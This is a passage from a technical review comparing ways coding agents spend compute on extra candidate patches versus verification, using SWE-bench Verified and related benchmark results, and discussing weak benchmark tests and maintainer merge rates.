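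The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. If every forecast is eight points too high, the ranking of the plans doesn't change. Write e for a plan's forecast minus its true success rate. The chosen plan has the highest forecast, so

regret ≤ e(chosen plan) − e(best plan).

When two plans are compared, any forecast error they share cancels out. On CodeContests, with each problem's example tests as the verifier, the largest forecast error among 13 plans averaged 6.0 points, but regret averaged only 0.6 points.

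The planner must also know what a candidate costs. On CodeContests, always using the strongest model was the best rule when every model charged the same price per token, but it lost 0.9 points when prices rose steeply with model size. SPLIT's regret stayed between 0.45 and 0.62 points under all five pricing schemes Iyengar tried.

### Choosing a threshold for coding agents

Iyengar's only test of the planner on software repair used stored attempts from 2025. The 32-billion-parameter R2E-Gym agent had made at least 22 attempts at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, and a language model had scored every patch from 0 to 1. For 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts per issue, the planner chose either to use no verifier or to accept only patches that scored above 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

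With a single attempt, the planner used no verifier, which was right because a threshold of 0.5 would have cut the solve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. With two attempts, it used a lenient threshold, and with four or more, it used a stricter one. Its average regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for always using a threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for submitting a random patch.

A second invented example shows why the best threshold rises with the number of attempts. Again, 40% of candidates are correct. The lenient threshold accepts 90% of correct patches and 50% of wrong ones, and the strict threshold accepts 60% of correct patches and 15% of wrong ones.

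| Candidates | No verifier | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 40% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 58% |

With only one or two candidates, the strict threshold often leaves nothing to submit.

The planner did well on these attempts only because it let both the verifier's rates vary with the difficulty of the issue. A simpler version that used the same true-accept rate for every issue had a regret of 2.36 points, hardly better than the fixed threshold, and wrongly chose the strictest threshold with 16 attempts.

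This experiment doesn't show how many checks a repair system should run. Every patch already had one score, so all the plans used the same amount of checking, and none gave up an attempt to make room for more checks. The list of plans also left out a better one. With two or more attempts, submitting the patch with the highest score did better than any of the thresholds. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) warns against treating the best plan tested as the best one possible.

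Emadi also argues that a fair comparison should include the cost of building a system:

total cost = development + updates + cost per task × number of tasks.

Developing SPLIT includes running the pilot. Six attempts at each of 246 issues, half of the set, would take 1,476 agent runs, and the user would also need a reliable way to label the patches. If a run costs $1 and the better plan saves 50 cents per issue, the savings would cover the cost of the runs alone after about 2,950 issues. A new model may require a new pilot, because the verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the patches.

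### Re-planning as results come in

A fixed plan spends the same amount on every issue, even if the verifier accepts the first patch. If the system picks at random among accepted patches, generating more candidates after the verifier has accepted one can't improve the result. The system can stop there and save the rest of the budget or spend it on issues with no accepted patch yet.

Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, using each problem's measured success rates and test results. The re-planning version also updated its estimates after every rejection, then chose the next problem and model by the chance of a correct, accepted solution per unit of budget.

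| Policy | Budget of 4 per problem | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2.9% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Stop at first accepted solution, save the rest | 2.8% | 6.9% | 10.9% | 15.2% |
| Stop, spend the rest on other problems | 3.0% | 7.2% | 11.7% | 16.0% |
| Re-plan, spend the rest on other problems | 3.2% | 7.8% | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Best fixed plan in hindsight | 3.2% | 7.3% | 11.9% | 16.5% |

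Stopping early and leaving the remaining compute unused took 5% to 25% less of the budget, with almost the same success rate. Re-planning and moving the saved compute to other problems raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 points over the fixed plan. Most of that gain came from stopping early, and re-planning helped only at the smaller budgets. The models almost never solved most of these problems, so there was little to gain from moving compute between them. The policy also ignores the risk of stopping at a wrong solution, which is greater with a less reliable verifier.

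Stopping early has produced similar savings in repair agents. Mohsin and colleagues tested a search procedure that stops work on an issue once the test results strongly favour a patch. Early stopping reduced the number of agent steps per solved issue from 728 to 503 without changing the solve rate. The stopping rules that Guo and colleagues built into Trae Agent also cut costs with little effect on the solve rate, but the agent didn't use the savings to work on other issues.

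Deciding which issues should get the saved compute is harder. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) studies neural solvers for combinatorial optimisation problems. It notes that if each extra sample helps less than the one before, it is optimal to keep giving the next sample to the problem where it would help most.

In practice, the system has to estimate those gains from a few samples, and luck can look like a real improvement. Suppose an agent makes four trial attempts at each of two equally hard issues and happens to solve one issue on its first try. A planner would give that issue fewer attempts. If the researchers then evaluate the plan on the same trial attempts, it appears to use fewer attempts without solving fewer issues, although new attempts at that issue might all fail. After correcting for this bias, the study found no detectable gain over an equal split on problems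 like those used to train the solvers.

With a verifier that returns scores, the system can stop when another candidate is no longer worth its cost. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, use a classic rule for this. It sets a target score τ at which the average improvement from one more candidate equals the cost of generating it:

E[max(score − τ, 0)] = cost of a candidate.

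If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and generating a candidate uses compute worth 0.02 on the same scale, the left side is (1 − τ)²/2 and τ is 0.8. The system stops at the first candidate that scores at least 0.8, which takes five attempts on average. The real distribution of scores is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate the target as candidates arrive. On chatbot replies, their method matched the scores of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer candidates. Those results treat the score itself as the goal, but in software repair the first very high score may belong to an overrated patch.

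The budget equation also assumes that the system finishes every candidate before judging it. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) instead predicts from the early steps of an attempt whether it will succeed. If the system runs eight attempts for the first fifth of their length and finishes only the most promising one, it uses as much compute as 8 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 2.4 full attempts.

On SWE-bench Verified, with eight attempts by Nemotron 3 Ultra, judging them on at most 20 steps raised the share of issues solved by 1.4 points over the best method that read complete attempts, and used 84.7% fewer tokens. With Qwen 3.6 27B, a 40-step limit gave a 0.8-point advantage and used 25.8% fewer tokens. Agents often correct small mistakes but rarely abandon a wrong idea about the cause of a bug, so the early steps reveal a lot about whether an attempt will succeed.

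### Giving some candidates more checks than others

The budget equation assumes that every candidate gets the same checks, but a system can run a light check first and use the thorough one only on patches that pass. In the first invented example, the light check accepts half of all candidates, so the average compute per candidate falls from 2.5 to 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2. An average budget of 10 then covers five candidates instead of four. Success rises from 69% to 72% if the light check accepts every patch that the thorough one would, and to 73% if the two checks make independent mistakes.

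Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, derive the best rule when the expensive check is always right and the system continues until a candidate passes. Let h be a candidate's chance of being correct given its cheap score. The system should run the expensive check only if h is above a threshold τ, where

v × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × c.

Here v is the compute needed for the more intensive check, and c is the compute needed to generate a candidate and score it with a lighter method. Suppose c is 1, v is 4, and half of the candidates have a 60% chance of being correct while the rest have a 10% chance. The threshold τ is then 40%, so the system should check only the better half, and finding a correct candidate takes 10 units of compute on average. Checking every candidate would raise this to 14.3. If v were 0.25, the threshold would fall to 7% and every candidate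 would be worth checking.

When these chances are unknown, the system can start with a small pool, check the top-ranked candidates, and enlarge the pool if none pass. On problems from LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark, this used 5.5 times less compute on average than the smallest fixed plan that always succeeded. That comparison favors the adaptive method because a fixed plan has to be large enough for the hardest problem. With the same average compute, the best fixed plan succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 100% for the adaptive method. Dughmi and colleagues checked the top-ranked candidates with the hidden tests and left out problems with no correct candidate. A repair system has no check that reliable and can't tell in advance which issues it can solve.

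A system that compares candidates in pairs can concentrate its checks on those that are hardest to rank, as *V₁* does, instead of comparing every pair. In a test on code-generation tasks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a budget of 64 model calls, *V₁* reached about 45% accuracy, compared with about 33% for scoring solutions separately.

*SWE-VERIFIER* tested a related way to divide the work within a single attempt. The small model still flagged the steps that needed checking, but the agent's own larger model selected among the proposed actions. This solved 73.3% of 202 issues at 1.29 times the cost of an unchecked attempt, compared with 72.0% at 1.24 times the cost when the small model did both jobs. Results varied by about three points between runs, so it is unclear whether using the larger model was worth the extra cost.

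## Has extra checking replaced extra candidates in direct comparisons?

Extra checking has only partly replaced extra candidates. In the comparison that came closest to a fair test, a system that checked each patch carefully solved more issues than eight ordinary attempts and took half as many agent steps, but its checks also changed which patches the agent wrote. When an agent just reviewed its own patch again, the extra compute was mostly wasted.

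### Differential-verification search

Mohsin and colleagues tried several ways of using compute on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with the same model (Qwen3-Coder-30B) and the same simple scaffold. Their best procedure, differential-verification search, works through up to eight combinations of a suspected location and a repair approach:

1. The agent writes a patch for one combination, along with a reproduction test.
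2. The system runs the test twice, once with the patch applied and once with it reverted.
3. If the test passes with the patch and fails without it, the patch scores 1.0. The score rises to 1.2 if the repository's existing tests also pass and the reproduction test runs the changed lines.
4. If the test passes with the patch but the other run gives no clear result, the patch scores 0.3.
5. If the test passes both times, the patch scores zero and the search drops that location.
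6. A score of 1.0 or more ends the search. Otherwise the agent tries another combination.

The second run, on the original code, reveals tests that never triggered the bug. Suppose a date parser rejects 29 February, and the agent's test uses 28 February by mistake. The test passes on both the original and the patched code, so it doesn't show whether the patch fixed the bug.

Some of the rules are crude. A test that passes both times may be too weak, so the search can drop the right location. A patch that breaks existing tests can still score 1.0 and end the search, because the system assumes those tests were already failing.

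| Procedure | Issues solved (of 500) | Agent steps | Steps per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 (37.8%) | 41,332 | 219 |
| Repeated self-checking | 184 (36.8%) | 189,371 | 1,029 |
| Independent retries | 221 (44.2%) | 130,564 | 591 |
| Eight samples | 234 (46.8%) | 275,943 | 1,179 |
| Differential-verification search | 264 (52.8%) | 132,697 | 503 |

The search solved 30 more issues than eight samples did, with 48% of the steps. The independent retries are a closer control because they took almost the same number of steps as the search, and the search solved 43 more issues than they did. Eight samples took more than twice as many steps as the independent retries but solved only 13 more issues.

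Better selection can't explain all of this apparent win for checking. With eight ordinary attempts per issue, the model produced at least one correct patch for about 239 issues, so even perfect selection among them would have solved fewer issues than the search did. The search must have found correct patches for at least 25 issues where the eight attempts had none. Its checks therefore helped by steering generation as well as by judging the results.

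The control's 234 is also very close to that limit of 239, which suggests that the figure depends on nearly perfect selection. On the 270 issues that Mohsin and colleagues kept out of training, at least one of eight candidates was correct for 46.7% of issues, but selection using the model's own tests yielded a correct patch for only 33.5%. An eight-sample system used in practice would probably do worse than the control, so the search's practical advantage may be larger than 30 issues.

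### Better evidence or better search?

Mohsin and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. The step totals below are calculated from the reported steps per solved issue.

| Version | Issues solved | Agent steps (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 264 | 133,000 |
| No early stopping | 264 | 192,000 |
| No regression or changed-line checks | 261 | 133,000 |
| No dropping of locations | 256 | 153,000 |
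| Four combinations instead of eight | 246 | 111,000 |
| No run on the reverted code | 237 | 158,000 |

Removing the run on the reverted code caused the largest drop, 27 fewer issues solved. It also disabled the rule for dropping locations, which depends on that second run. Dropping locations accounted for eight issues on its own, so if the effects are additive, the other 19 or so came from better judgments about which patches to accept. Without the second run, the search stopped early on 118 issues instead of 102, presumably because misleading tests ended it too soon.

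The search without the second run still solved 16 more issues than independent retries, though it took about 21% more steps. Trying different locations and approaches therefore seems to explain part of the 43-issue lead, and better evidence seems to explain a larger part.

In this comparison, better checking made extra candidates more valuable rather than replacing them. Going from four combinations to eight solved 18 more issues and took about 21,500 more steps, or roughly 1,200 per additional issue. Going from independent retries to eight samples took about 11,200 steps per additional issue.

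The size of the advantage is uncertain. Agent steps vary in how many tokens they use, and step counts leave out the time spent running tests, which the search does more often. Mohsin and colleagues also studied failures on all 500 issues while developing their methods, so the search may work better on these issues than on others. Single-attempt results vary too. The run in the first table solved 189 issues, but the single attempts reported for two subsets of the benchmark add up to only about 164, a difference nearly as large as the search's lead over eight samples.

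Like the selective step checks in *SWE-VERIFIER*, this search uses its checks to change what the agent does next.

### Reviewing the same patch again

Repeated self-checking did worst in Mohsin and colleagues' comparison. After the agent submitted a patch, the system prompted it to assume the patch was wrong and look for a reason it would fail. The agent had to work out the correct result from the issue text, trace the cause of the bug, write a throwaway test and try edge cases. It did this audit up to three times per attempt.

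Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code, although 63% of the final patches were wrong. Self-checking took 4.6 times as many steps as a single attempt and solved five fewer issues. Independent retries solved 37 more issues than self-checking and took 31% fewer steps.

Part of the problem is that the agent reviews a patch with the same understanding of the issue that it used to write the patch. In *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to get around this by hiding the issue. Their system, RETRACE, shows the model a patch and the code the agent looked at, and asks what problem the patch appears to solve. It then compares the answer with the real issue. If a user reported that a function fails on empty lists but the model infers a fix for lists containing empty strings, the agent may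 have solved the wrong problem.

RETRACE reconstructs the agent's reasoning and intended change from the issue and the trajectory, without using the patch. If the patch doesn't match the issue or the intended change, RETRACE gives the agent specific instructions for revising it.

The comparison method, Self-Refine, reviews the patch against the original issue and revises it up to three times, with a similar compute budget. The OpenHands rows cover 120 issues, and the other rows cover all 500.

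| Agent and model | One attempt | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 37.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.0% |

On mini-SWE-agent, ordinary review made both models slightly worse, while RETRACE improved both. The same model did the checking each time, so a check can add information without a stronger judge. On a sample of 120 issues with GPT-5 mini, each direction alone raised the number solved from 60 to 68, and both together raised it to 73.

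Ordinary review did help GPT-5 mini on OpenHands, where it accounted for 19 of the 23 issues that RETRACE gained. OpenHands started from a much lower solve rate than mini-SWE-agent on the same 120 issues, so perhaps many of its patches had faults that any review would catch.

Li and colleagues ran each configuration once and didn't compare RETRACE with a second independent attempt. Their results favour one kind of checking over another, but don't show that checking beats generating another candidate. The cost figures don't show this either. RETRACE reportedly cost $0.06 per issue with GPT-5 mini, compared with $0.07 for the agent alone, which is odd because RETRACE starts after the agent has written a patch.

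Another review experiment found almost no change in benchmark results. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) had an agent review its finished patches with the help of written guidance. Of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, 405 passed both before and after the review and 85 failed both times. In a separate comparison on 44 selected issues, the original patches and the guided reviews each solved 33, and ordinary reviews solved 32. An ordinary review took an average of ten minutes and about 46,000 output tokens. (Reviews may improve behaviour that the benchmark doesn't test. The guided review changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed both times.)

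*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested 17 designs with seven coding models and found that review by a separate critic gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than requiring the agent to pass a check before finishing. Adding review rounds or critics raised scores by as much as 3.5 percentage points on one of the two coding benchmarks. The paper compared the designs with each other and with an unreviewed agent, but not with generating another attempt, so it doesn't show which of the two helps more.

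### Removing checks to pay for attempts

The tests an agent runs during an attempt are also a form of checking, and removing them would free compute for more candidates. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how removing them would affect a single attempt, using the first 100 issues from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, the agent could run anything. In another, it was told not to run tests or project scripts, and most would fail anyway because the project's dependencies were missing.

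The ban lowered the solve rate of the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, by an average of 1.25 points, which was not statistically significant. It cut Claude Code's token use by 56–62% and its running time by 48–54%. Two Claude Code attempts without tests would therefore use 76–88% as many tokens as one ordinary attempt. Whether they would solve more issues depends on how well the system could choose between the two patches, which can't be measured from single attempts.

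The tests helped little because they seldom changed the outcome. Between 54% and 66% of the commercial agents' attempts needed only one edit. In 81–100% of these agents' failures, the patch had passed the agent's own checks. The agents also found the right file more than 95% of the time without running anything, so reproducing the bug did little to help them find it.

A weaker agent, OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 10% of issues with or without tests, but did best when it could run exactly one. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents should decide when a test is worth running. Their finding is compatible with the large benefit of the second run in differential-verification search. In that search, a bad result rejects the patch or makes the agent try something else, but this rarely happens with a test that almost every patch passes.

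### What the next dollar buys

Sunkaraneni and colleagues show the trade-off more clearly because they kept the same candidates and varied only the checking. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, made eight independent attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue. A separate single run solved 67.0%. Coverage was 79.0% with eight candidates and 79.2% with sixteen.

The full selection procedure uses the critics and pairwise comparisons described earlier. Critics judge each patch five times and remove only those that never get a favourable verdict. The comparator sees each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if the comparator prefers it both times. This procedure solved 76.4% of issues, which is

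(76.4 − 67.0) / (79.0 − 67.0) ≈ 78%

of the possible improvement over a single run.

Cheaper versions did nearly as well. The costs in the table include generating all eight candidates. The last column gives the extra cost per additional issue solved, compared with the row above.

| Selection method | Cost per issue | Issues solved | Cost of each additional solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $0.899 | 68.40% | – |
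| Knockout tournament | $0.951 | 75.20% | $0.76 |
| All pairs, one vote each | $0.969 | 75.48% | $6 |
| All pairs, three votes each | $1.104 | 76.16% | $20 |
| Five critic calls, then three votes per pair | $1.247 | 76.36% | $72 |
| All pairs, fifteen votes each, no critics | $1.854 | 75.89% | no gain |

Once eight candidates have been generated, the first comparisons are good value. Choosing among them with one vote per pair costs seven cents per issue, or $35 for the whole benchmark, and solves about 35 more issues than choosing at random, or about one per dollar. Going from one vote to three costs another $67.50 and solves three or four more. Beyond three votes, the differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

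Those low prices exclude the cost of generating the candidates, which is about 11 cents each. Generating eight candidates and comparing every pair once costs 86 cents more per issue than submitting a single random candidate, and it raises the share of issues solved by 7.1 percentage points. That works out to about $12 for each additional solved issue.

These figures also show that it is worth giving up a candidate to pay for some checking. Dropping the eighth candidate would save 11 cents, more than enough to pay for one vote on every remaining pair. The first candidate has an average success rate of 68.4%, and the other seven together raise coverage by 10.6 points. On average, each candidate adds no more coverage than the one before, so the eighth adds at most 1.5 points, while a single round of comparisons gained 7.1 points.

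After three votes per pair, this agent had little left to gain from either more votes or more candidates. Doubling the pool to sixteen candidates would cost at least another $450 for the benchmark and raise coverage by only one issue, so even a perfect verifier could resolve at most one more issue with the extra candidates.

The full system failed to solve 118 issues. For 105 of them (89%), it had no correct candidate, and for the other 13 it had one but chose a wrong candidate instead. Extra money might do more good if spent on a different model, especially for those 105 issues. Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite a 76.4% solve rate for Claude Opus 4.5 at $1.05 per issue, which is about the same solve rate and price as eight nano attempts with checking, though the two results come from different setups.

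With five critic calls per patch and three votes per pair, checking accounted for 28% of the spending but only 2.8% of the tokens. The shares differ because most of the repair attempts' tokens were input from rereading a long history, while the judges wrote about 40% of all output tokens.

### The same test with other agents

Sunkaraneni and colleagues repeated the experiment with candidates from three other models. The selected results below use three votes per pair and no critics.

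| Model that wrote the patches | Random choice | Selected | Coverage | Failures with a correct candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 29% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 35% |

The last column is the share of unsolved issues that the agent would have solved by choosing a different candidate patch. This share was more than twice as large for Gemma as for GPT-5.4 nano, so better checking could have helped Gemma much more. But for about two thirds of Gemma's unsolved issues, none of the candidate patches was correct.

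With the Gemma candidates, submitting the shortest patch solved 62.8% of issues, more than the judge did, and used no extra compute. But the same rule solved only 29.4% with the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B patches, well below random choice. Choosing the patch most similar to the others was more reliable. It beat random choice with all four models and also beat the judge with Gemma. A user would need some labelled results to find out which method suits a particular agent.

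### More votes or more information

The most useful follow-up kept the Qwen3.6-27B candidates fixed and changed what the comparator had access to. In one version it was given only the issue and the patches, and in the other it could also use the repository. Coverage was 79.2% both times, so any improvement had to come from selection.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measure the comparator's edge over a coin toss as

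edge = (1 − tie rate) × (accuracy when there is no tie − ½).

Without the repository, the comparator tied on 32% of pairs containing one correct and one wrong patch and was right on 56% of the rest, an edge of 0.04 over chance. With the repository, it tied about as often but was right on 63% of the rest, which raised the edge to 0.09. The solve rate rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, which is 13 more issues solved. The reported share of the gap between random choice and perfect selection that the comparator recovered rose from 24% to 40%.

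Those two shares assume that a random choice solves about 63% of issues, but the results for all four models give 66.4% for this model. With the higher figure, the shares would be about 5% and 25%. The gain of 13 issues is the same with either figure.

If votes were independent, the number needed for a given reliability would be roughly inversely proportional to the square of the edge, so better information that raised the edge from 0.04 to 0.09 would help as much as collecting about five times as many votes. The advantage of better information may be greater in practice, because repeated votes share many of the same mistakes.

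Access to the repository also made each judgment much slower. The comparator in this experiment was weak. Selection from the same Qwen candidates reached 72.3% in the comparison of four models, better than either version here. The experiment shows that information can improve a given judge, but a better judge may help even more.

A more expensive check doesn't always give better information. In the rubric experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, comparing the Qwen3-32B candidates with a reference patch cost about $0.74 per issue, two and a half times as much as using rubrics, but led to fewer solved issues.

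In a related experiment, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*) tested what helps an agent fix a patch that has already failed. They gave six models one chance to revise each of 126 failed patches for SWE-bench Verified issues, and varied three kinds of help: an extra planning step, information about the task, and results from running tests. They tried all eight combinations on the same patches so they could measure what each kind of help added with and without the others.

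The most useful help was a specification of where to change the code and how it should behave, which raised the average share of held-out tests passed by 5 to 10 percentage points. The location alone gave no benefit, while the required behaviour alone gave about half the full benefit. Test results added at most three points, and code retrieved from the repository added little or nothing.

That last result does not necessarily conflict with the benefit of repository access for the comparator. Lyu and colleagues retrieved code with a keyword search based on the issue text, and the models used it to revise a patch rather than to choose between two. Code related to the issue may help a judge see which of two changes is in the right place without helping an agent work out the right change.

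The specification was written from the human fix, which a system in real use wouldn't have. The result still suggests that many failed attempts need a better understanding of the issue, which another vote or test run is unlikely to provide. Agents don't seem to recognise this. When Lyu and colleagues let four leading models choose one kind of help for coding tasks, three of them chose test results 95–100% of the time and improved less than they would have with a random choice.

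### When more attempts keep paying

More attempts are a good use of compute when the check is reliable and many unsolved issues remain that the agent can sometimes solve. *FC-SWE* (2026) shows this under ideal conditions. Its base model made up to eleven attempts at each of 500 tasks. The benchmark checked every patch, and the agent tried again only after a failure.

| Maximum attempts | Average attempts used | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
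|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.36 million | 27.9% |
| 4 | 2.93 | 6.98 million | 48.1% |
| 8 | 4.85 | 11.60 million | 58.0% |
| 11 | 6.08 | 14.51 million | 61.1% |

Raising the limit from one attempt to four used 4.62 million more tokens per task and added 20.2 points. Raising it from four to eight used another 4.62 million and added 9.9 points. The return fell by half but was still far above what GPT-5.4 nano got from going beyond eight candidates. The *FC-SWE* model solved only 27.9% of tasks on its first attempt, which left much more room for later attempts to raise the score.

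Extra attempts can add very little when the benchmark's tests aren't available to choose among them. On the 270 issues that Mohsin and colleagues held out, their untrained model solved 31.9% with one attempt and 33.5% when its own tests chose among eight. After training in both repair and testing, it solved 43.0% with one attempt and 50.5% with eight. The seven extra attempts therefore added 1.6 points before training and 7.5 after. Coverage beyond the first attempt grew much less, from 14.8 points to 17.7, so most of the difference came from the model's tests getting better at recognising correct patches.

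When a reliable check is available, the order also matters. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) compares policies after subtracting the costs of generation and checking. Generating three patches and checking them all was rarely the best policy. Checking one patch at a time, and moving to the next only after a failure, did best when checks cost little or the agent was likely to succeed. On the SWE-bench tasks, however, the check was again the benchmark's own tests. A real system wouldn't have those tests, so it would sometimes stop at a wrong patch.

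## Do the findings hold beyond SWE-bench Verified?

Most of the comparisons so far use SWE-bench Verified, whose hidden tests pass some wrong patches and fail some correct ones. Experiments with stricter tests, human reviewers and longer tasks suggest that checking patches is harder than those comparisons imply, and that it is more valuable when later work depends on the patch.

### How flawed tests distort the comparison

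Suppose an agent never writes a correct patch for some issue, but each of its wrong patches has a 10% chance of passing the hidden tests. Over eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%.

The benchmark then shows 57% coverage where the true figure is zero. With a single attempt, the error would have been only 10 points. Weak tests therefore make extra candidates look more useful than they are. They also inflate the selection gap, because a verifier that rightly rejects a wrong patch that passed the tests appears to have missed a correct one.

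Hidden tests that miss bugs also distort measurements of the verifier. Suppose 60 of 100 patches pass the hidden tests, but 12 of those 60 are wrong. Of these 60, a perfect verifier accepts only the 48 correct patches, so its measured true-accept rate is 80%. A verifier that misses the same bugs as the hidden tests accepts all 60 and scores 100%.

Tests that are too strict cause the opposite error. If 10 of the 40 patches that fail the tests are correct, a perfect verifier accepts those 10 and appears to have a false-accept rate of 25%.

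### UTBoost and SWE-ABS

To find weak tests, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, generated new ones and compared how patches behaved on them:

1. GPT-4o reads the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository, and finds where new tests belong.
2. It writes 61 versions of the new tests, nearly all at a high temperature for variety.
3. The system runs them on the human fix and on agents' patches that passed the original tests.
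4. If the results differ, two of the researchers decide by hand whether the original tests were too weak.

One issue concerned a function in Seaborn, a Python plotting library, that fits a curve to x and y values. The function had to handle missing data, but the original test covered only the case where both values were missing. A patch from an IBM agent passed that test but raised an error when only x was missing.

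Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with weak tests and added stronger tests. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for these tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed the new ones. The researchers also repaired the program that reads the benchmark's test logs, which had misread many test names. Together, the corrections exposed 169 wrong patches and changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard positions. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and the runner-up's fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied. Many of the differences between selection methods are as small as these changes.

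A later project found far more weak tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) first wrote tests for code connected to the human fix that the original tests never ran. They then had a language model create faulty versions of the fix that still passed, and wrote tests to catch those. The new suites covered 50.2% of the Verified tasks and rejected 19.8% of the patches from 30 leading agents that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

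The true share of wrong patches is probably lower than that. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems, which found that 7.8% of passing patches on Verified were wrong. The *SWE-ABS* tests also draw on the human fix, so they can require behaviour not described in the issue.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined this problem on 90 Django patches that had all passed the original tests. The *SWE-ABS* tests labeled 60 of them wrong. After rechecking every label, the researchers counted 55 as wrong. For 32 of those 55, a language model judged that the issue may not require what the failing test checks. It found a clear requirement for only six.

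### Reviewing patches that already pass

Shen and colleagues tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers on the same 90 patches. Each reviewer could read the repository and run its own tests. The last column gives the ratio of the true-accept rate to the false-accept rate.

| Reviewer | Effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
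| Opus 5.5 | low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 | 1.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 | 2.0 |
| Opus 5.5 | high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 | 2.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 | 1.7 |

Moving Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong patches, at about 41 cents each. Moving it from medium to high caught one more, for $2.30. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, a medium-effort review raises the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

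These ratios are well below the 4.4 and 4.7 that Lu and colleagues measured for tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One likely reason is that the wrong patches here had already passed one set of tests, which removed the obvious failures. The labels also matter, because without the 32 disputed patches, the experiment no longer shows conclusively that high effort beats low effort for any of the three models.

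### What is left to gain on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw is that the tests require details the issue doesn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.

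OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks, so they must have seen that material in training. Memory can help an agent write a patch and help a verifier recognise a correct one, but neither benefit carries over to private code. Memory can also mislead a verifier. In tests by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the human fixes when given only the issue text. When its reviews relied on such memories, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise, though those patches may have been harder to judge.

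Scores have kept rising. On 1 September 2026, the leaderboard of the benchmarking company Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all in mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed what the tests required.

A score of 97% leaves 15 of the 500 issues unsolved, so neither more candidates nor better selection can add more than three points. At $1.29 per attempt, a second attempt at every issue would cost $645, or at least $43 for each additional issue solved. A verifier that rejects 5% of correct patches would reject about 24 of them, which is more than the 15 wrong ones. Comparing selection methods for frontier agents now requires harder tasks.

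### What maintainers would merge

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most projects apply. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches from five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

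Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers approved only 68%. After METR adjusted for this, the agents' merge rate was still 24 points below their benchmark score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

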